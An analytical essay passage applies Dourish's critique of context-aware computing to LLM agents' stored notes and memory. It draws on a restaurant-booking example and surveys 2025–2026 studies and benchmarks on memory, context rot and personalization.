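If the user is still deciding what kind of dinner Thursday's will be while she compares two restaurants, no earlier record could contain the answer. Dourish based his objection to context-aware computing on situations like this. He was criticising systems whose designers had listed the relevant features in advance. A language-model agent can work out what matters for each request from the user's messages, without such a list. But it also keeps notes, which it usually writes in one situation and uses in another.

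### Dourish's assumptions in today's agents

An agent may drop one of Dourish's four assumptions while it handles a request and make the same assumption again in its notes.

| Assumption | While handling a request | While writing and keeping notes |
|---|---|---|
| Context is information. | The agent can use only what reaches its input, but it can treat a fact as relevant to one dinner and not to another. | A note stores a fact about the user, often without the activity to which it mattered. |
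| Designers can define context in advance. | No designer has to list the features. | The agent has to guess which features will matter later. |
| Context is stable. | The agent can judge relevance afresh. | A note with no condition or end date covers every later request on its subject. |
| Context is separate from the activity. | The agent can settle the situation with the user as they talk. | The agent's own actions become part of the record it reads next time. |

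Agents can identify, though imperfectly, when a fact such as Ortiz's job title matters to an activity. Lu and colleagues' classifier did much the same when it identified whether a preference applied.

The clearest change is that nobody has to define the relevant features beforehand. If one of Ortiz's messages mentions crutches, the agent can look for a restaurant without stairs, even if no designer thought of crutches. With the Context Toolkit, a developer would have had to build a component for them. Developers still limit an agent's evidence by choosing which apps it can open and what it should save, but they don't have to foresee what that evidence will mean.

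The assumption of stability is harder to remove. *Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists the factors that memory systems use to choose notes for a request. These include similar meaning and recent or frequent use, the latter on the theory that "if something was useful before, it might be useful again". That is reasonable for a vegetarian's diet. But for the restaurant user, a run of client dinners would raise the ranking of the note about quiet restaurants just before a friend's birthday.

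Agents have made context and activity harder to separate, though not in the way Dourish wanted. Manheim points out in *Context on Context* that agents now choose, compress and retrieve their own input and write notes to use later, so anything they can change in their surroundings may become part of a later input. Suppose the assistant books a quiet restaurant and records the evening as a client dinner. That record will influence how it understands the next request about Ortiz. Dourish thought that the people involved produce context together, but the assistant produced this piece of context alone, and the user may never see it.

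The result can also be inconsistent when several agents share files. Manheim notes that changing a file doesn't alter text another agent has already loaded. One agent could correct Ortiz's entry to "friend" while another, still working from the old version, books the quiet table.

### The case that agents meet the critique

Developers call the work of choosing and organising what a model receives "context engineering". Hua and colleagues argue that the practice is more than twenty years old and that the Context Toolkit was an early example. In the first era they describe, from the 1990s to 2020, machines could use only structured signals such as location or time of day, so designers had to translate people's intentions into a form that software could process. In the present era, models can interpret ordinary language and images, even when these are ambiguous or incomplete.

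Their example of an older system is a phone that goes silent whenever its owner is in the office. A newer system can read the earlier paragraphs of a research paper and suggest what the next section should cover. They call such systems "context-cooperative" because the systems take part in the user's work instead of reacting to her surroundings.

This is the strongest argument that agents answer the critique, at least on the weak reading of Dourish, which says only that no list fixed in advance will suit every occasion. An agent that reads the request and the available evidence before deciding what matters has no such list. It can revise its decision when the user adds something, and ask her when the evidence is insufficient. The research paper is a favourable example, however, because most of what the system needs is already written down, while much of what matters about dinner with Ortiz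 never was.

Hua and colleagues also keep the older definition of context and put it into mathematical form. If *E*<sub>rel</sub> is the set of people, places and things relevant to an interaction, and Char(*e*) is the information that characterises one of them, then

*C* = ⋃ Char(*e*), for every *e* in *E*<sub>rel</sub>

The context *C* is everything that characterises the relevant entities. For the dinner, these include the user, Ortiz and the restaurants, so *C* contains Ortiz's employer, nut allergy, six years as a client and three years as a friend.

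Dourish would probably object to two features of this formula. It takes the set of relevant entities as given, although he thought people work out what is relevant as they go along. Char(*e*) also depends only on the entity, so the description of Ortiz is the same for a birthday as for a contract negotiation. Hua and colleagues account for the activity in a later step, where a processing function suited to the task can select the most relevant elements of *C*. Nearly everything that concerned Dourish happens in that selection, which a designer used to make once for all users and a model can now make for each request. Whether this answers his objections depends on how well models select, which experiments would have to test.

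The paper's speculative last era shows where better selection stops helping. Hua and colleagues imagine machines "understanding human intentions more deeply than humans themselves". Such a machine might know better than the user which restaurants are safe for Ortiz, and might even predict better than either of them that they will end up discussing the contract. But if both of them treat the evening as a birthday dinner, it is hard to see how the machine could be right to insist that it was a business dinner.

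### How the problem returns in the notes

The opposing case starts from the fact that an agent can't read a long-standing user's whole history for every request, so the history has to be shortened, usually before the request arrives. In one method, which Hua and colleagues call "self-baking", the agent turns its raw history into summaries, structured facts or vectors that it can keep. They consider this the difference between storing the past and learning from it.

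When an agent writes a summary, it has to choose which circumstances to keep without knowing the later request. Dourish said that designers couldn't make this choice in advance. Unlike designers, a model can tailor the choice to one user, but it can't predict which circumstances will matter later any better than they can. HabitusMem, for example, became much less accurate when it had to write its memories without seeing the request.

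An agent can reduce the loss by keeping the original conversations. Hua and colleagues describe layered memories in which each summary links back to the details behind it. But the agent needs a reason to follow the link, and an unqualified summary such as "prefers quiet restaurants" doesn't provide one.

*Operative Contexts*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes stored memory from the operative context, which is the information that guides what an agent does. A defender of agents can use this distinction to argue that Dourish's critique applies only to stored memory. On this view, the note about quiet restaurants is material the agent can use to form the operative context when the user makes a request.

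*Operative Contexts* points out that this defence is weak because the user may not know what the operative context is. The paper uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for cases where outdated, uncertain, wrongly scoped or unsuitable information guides the agent's action and the user can't see it. If the assistant books a quiet restaurant for the birthday, the user sees the reservation but not the assumption that Ortiz was coming as a client. The paper therefore argues that users should be able to inspect the operative context, so that they and the agent can repair it together.

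Showing the user the stored notes wouldn't be enough, because Liang and colleagues found that a note's scope did not reliably predict what an agent would do with it. A better way to check whether a note affected the choice would be to run the request again without it. If the assistant then picks a lively restaurant instead, the note made the difference, and the assistant can tell the user so before booking. This check can miss a note's effect when two notes lead to the same choice, because removing either one leaves the booking unchanged.

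### What professionals reported

In *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) apply Dourish's view to generative AI at work. They argue that context engineering repeats the mistake of context-aware computing by collecting data about situations as if the data would keep its meaning. They interviewed 15 professionals in the United States and Canada, including a physician, a radiologist, an accountant and an animator. They chose these participants from 235 eligible applicants for their varied jobs and frequent use of AI. Eleven volunteered to demonstrate their methods or share past work on screen, and the other four demonstrated prompting when asked. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts with 59 descriptive codes, grouped the codes into broader categories and then reanalysed the interviews using those categories.

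They describe two ways in which stored context fails. One is "context rot", in which the context loses value over time. For example, a person may ask about food allergens because a guest is coming to dinner, and an assistant that records a permanent change of diet will be wrong by the next day. One participant, a biologist, had once told ChatGPT that a certain technique could be the best choice for a type of experiment. When he later asked for new ideas, it kept recommending that technique, apparently because he had suggested it.

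"Context collapse", a term from research on social media, is the mixing of situations that a person needs to keep apart. A lawyer may have two clients whose documents look alike, and must not let material from one case into the other. The participants did most of the work of keeping situations apart themselves. They kept a thread for each project, used different tools for different purposes, or gave the AI only jobs where a rough answer was enough. One asked for eight-sentence summaries and cut them down to the two or three sentences his newsletter needed.

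The interviews are better evidence for rot than for collapse. The lawyer example is hypothetical. The radiologist received suggestions about children's diseases for a middle-aged man, and a research analyst who wanted doctors in nuclear medicine got physicists with doctorates. A model could make both mistakes without storing anything about its user. Fifteen interviews are also too few to show how common either problem is.

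Interviews by Moss and colleagues show that documents are often a useful part of a user's context, although the researchers write that context, for users, is "something else entirely" from a set of documents. The physician had stored hundreds of pages of personal writing in ChatGPT's memory, then used it to answer a department's interview questions. The physician said the answers "sounded exactly like me", and they needed few changes. The researchers marked 28 mentions of results that suited the participant's context and 10 of interactions that caused trouble. The interviewers asked about both good and bad experiences, so these counts are not success rates, but they make it hard to argue that stored material is useless.

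The physician also gave an example of context that never reaches the system. During a ward round, somebody asks whether a patient with kidney disease can start a certain drug. The physician looks it up while the others move on to the next problem, then brings the answer back to the team, which decides to wait for a heart scan. The tool receives only a question about a drug and a disease, not the conversation that determines what the answer is for.

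Moss and colleagues suggest giving stored information an expiry date and asking users whether it still holds. An assistant giving investment advice might ask whether the user is still saving for a house, as she was six months ago. The researchers had found no public system that did this. An expiry date would help with validity, but somebody has to choose it in advance, and Ortiz can change from friend to client during a meal. Asking the user is closer to Dourish's view because it shows her what the assistant has assumed and lets her reject it.

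### Tests that need one right answer

The critique also applies to the tests. To score an agent automatically, researchers usually need a correct answer for each case, so they prefer cases on which people agree. Yoon and colleagues say they removed cases from BenchPreS, their test of style preferences in formal messages, where judgements might vary with social or cultural interpretation.

Each correct answer in BenchPreS is a label

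*g*(*t*, *a*) = 1 if the preference should apply, and 0 if it should not

where *t* is the recipient and the task, and *a* is the preference. The user doesn't appear in the formula. Emoji in a message to a financial adviser count as a mistake, and they would still count as one if the user had known that adviser for twenty years. The recipient's category settles the matter, much as "client" did in the rule for booking restaurants.

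The filtering is reasonable for Yoon and colleagues' question. People don't need a theory of context to see that a model fails when it tells jokes to a tax official. Lu and colleagues' annotators also agreed almost every time, although they labeled much more varied situations. Such high agreement shows that many situations are settled enough for a stranger to label from a few sentences. This is evidence against the strong reading of Dourish, at least if it implies that outsiders can't tell what matters in a situation.

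It doesn't show how many everyday situations are this clear, because the researchers wrote or selected the ones they tested. The annotators could also agree with each other and still be wrong about a particular user. And a written scene ends at the moment of the request, so nobody in it can go on to change the subject or the purpose of the evening.

The meaning of an agent's score depends heavily on how many of a user's requests come from clear situations. Suppose an agent does well in 90 percent of clear situations. If 90 percent of the user's requests come from such situations, the agent will do well on 81 to 91 percent of all requests, depending on how it handles the rest. If only half do, the range is 45 to 95 percent.

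Researchers could keep the disputed cases and change what counts as success. If annotators disagree about whether a client's birthday dinner calls for a quiet restaurant, the agent could pass by asking the user or by offering both quiet and livelier restaurants, and fail by assuming one reading is correct. The study of what users and agents had agreed on similarly requires the agent to check an arrangement the user never accepted. Annotators would still have to agree that a case is ambiguous, but that may be easier than agreeing on the right interpretation.

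### Evidence from people's own requests and records

Three studies from 2026 use real people or records of what people did. Each allows some kind of correction, but none lets a person dispute the assistant's view of the situation while the assistant is acting on it.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people to judge answers to their own questions. Each participant used a prompt in their personal ChatGPT account to produce a profile and a list of recent questions, then added events from the past month. For each question, the researchers retrieved nine memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 write one answer with them and one without. Participants chose between the two answers without being told which one used the memories. The researchers also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the model to use the memories.

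| Instruction | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memories gave no clear advantage under the first two instructions, and people liked the answers less when the model used as many memories as it could. These 821 judgements don't show how often memory helps in general, because the researchers picked the pairs in which memory had changed the answer most. Under the middle instruction, participants chose the answer with memories 48.1 percent of the time when Claude wrote it and 30.7 percent when Gemini did.

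In one case, a person asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting. The memories suggested that "them" meant three Spider-Man films, and the person slightly preferred the answer that used this information. In another, a person with a presentation due the next day asked when to work on it. One answer proposed noon because the profile listed it as the person's most productive time, but the person much preferred the answer without memories. Neither person explained their choice. The second person's choice may have had little to do with the proposed time, since differences in headings and length predicted people's choices better than any feature of how the answers used memory.

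Automatic judges picked answers with memories more often than the participants did. On the 291 pairs with a clear preference, GPT-5.2 picked the answer with memories 67.2 percent of the time when it judged each pair in both orders, compared with 45.0 percent for the participants. A benchmark that uses a model to judge which answer a user would prefer may therefore reward an agent for using memories the user would rather it left out.

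Even the participants did not provide a fixed answer key. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0 percent. Random error could explain this. If each person had a settled preference and reported it wrongly one time in five, the two reports would match with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

ignoring ties. A model that always knew the true preference would then score only 80 percent against a single report. But the participants' circumstances may also have changed over the three days, so that a different answer really did suit them better. The agreement rate can't tell these explanations apart, and Dourish's argument is about the second.

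Participants could edit their profiles before the comparisons and add notes to their choices, but they could not tell the assistant when it had misread the occasion.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*. Their JARVIS-Bench uses logs of meals, work, travel, shopping and other activities that 42 participants kept for 28 to 44 days. About half of the roughly 440 events per person are real, and language models generated the rest to fill the gaps. The participants also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and the study tested whether 54 models could answer the same questions from the logs.

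The models averaged 34.8 percent with no information about the person and 47.2 percent with the full log. Guessing would give 25 percent. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 55.0 percent with the log and 73.2 percent when it also had a profile and a summary drawn from the person's own survey answers. Daily records therefore contain useful evidence about what people like. But each survey question has one right answer per person for the whole month, so the score doesn't show whether a preference would apply on a particular evening.

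Another part of the test comes closer to that. Participants had marked the moments when they would have wanted help, and ten models tried to identify these among 254 events, 111 of which were marked. The best F1 score over all events was 70.5 percent. Always answering "yes" would have scored 60.8 percent, and several models did no better. The models also gave a reason for each prediction, and no model's reasons matched the participants' own more than 39.6 percent of the time. None of the ten was among the newest models, so current ones may do better.

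Zhang and colleagues let participants veto their own records, though not what an agent later concluded from them. Before releasing a record, they showed it to the person it described, along with some of the invented events, and asked whether it felt like a plausible stretch of life. If it didn't, they generated the events again. Of the 50 people who had logged enough and finished the survey, eight never confirmed their record and are not in the benchmark. Excluding them makes the remaining records more trustworthy, but it may also remove the people whose lives were hardest to reconstruct, just as dropping disputed cases removes the situations that are hardest to label.

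PersonaMem-v3, by Jiang and colleagues, has the most behavioural data but the least contact with the people it came from. Its simulated users can ask for more or less of a topic in their social-media feeds, and the test checks whether the system still complies after one day, three days and a week. The eight systems scored between 72.6 and 77.5 percent at following these requests. When they had to predict from past behaviour which post a user would engage with next, they scored between 25.2 and 35.3 percent. The gap suggests that a plain statement from the user helps a great deal, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

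In the test, however, a language model writes those statements. To protect privacy, the source data draws each "user" from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests, and GPT-5.5 then adds a personality, a writing style and conversations. None of the 200 users is a real person, so there is nobody to ask whether an inferred preference was right or whether it fitted the situation.
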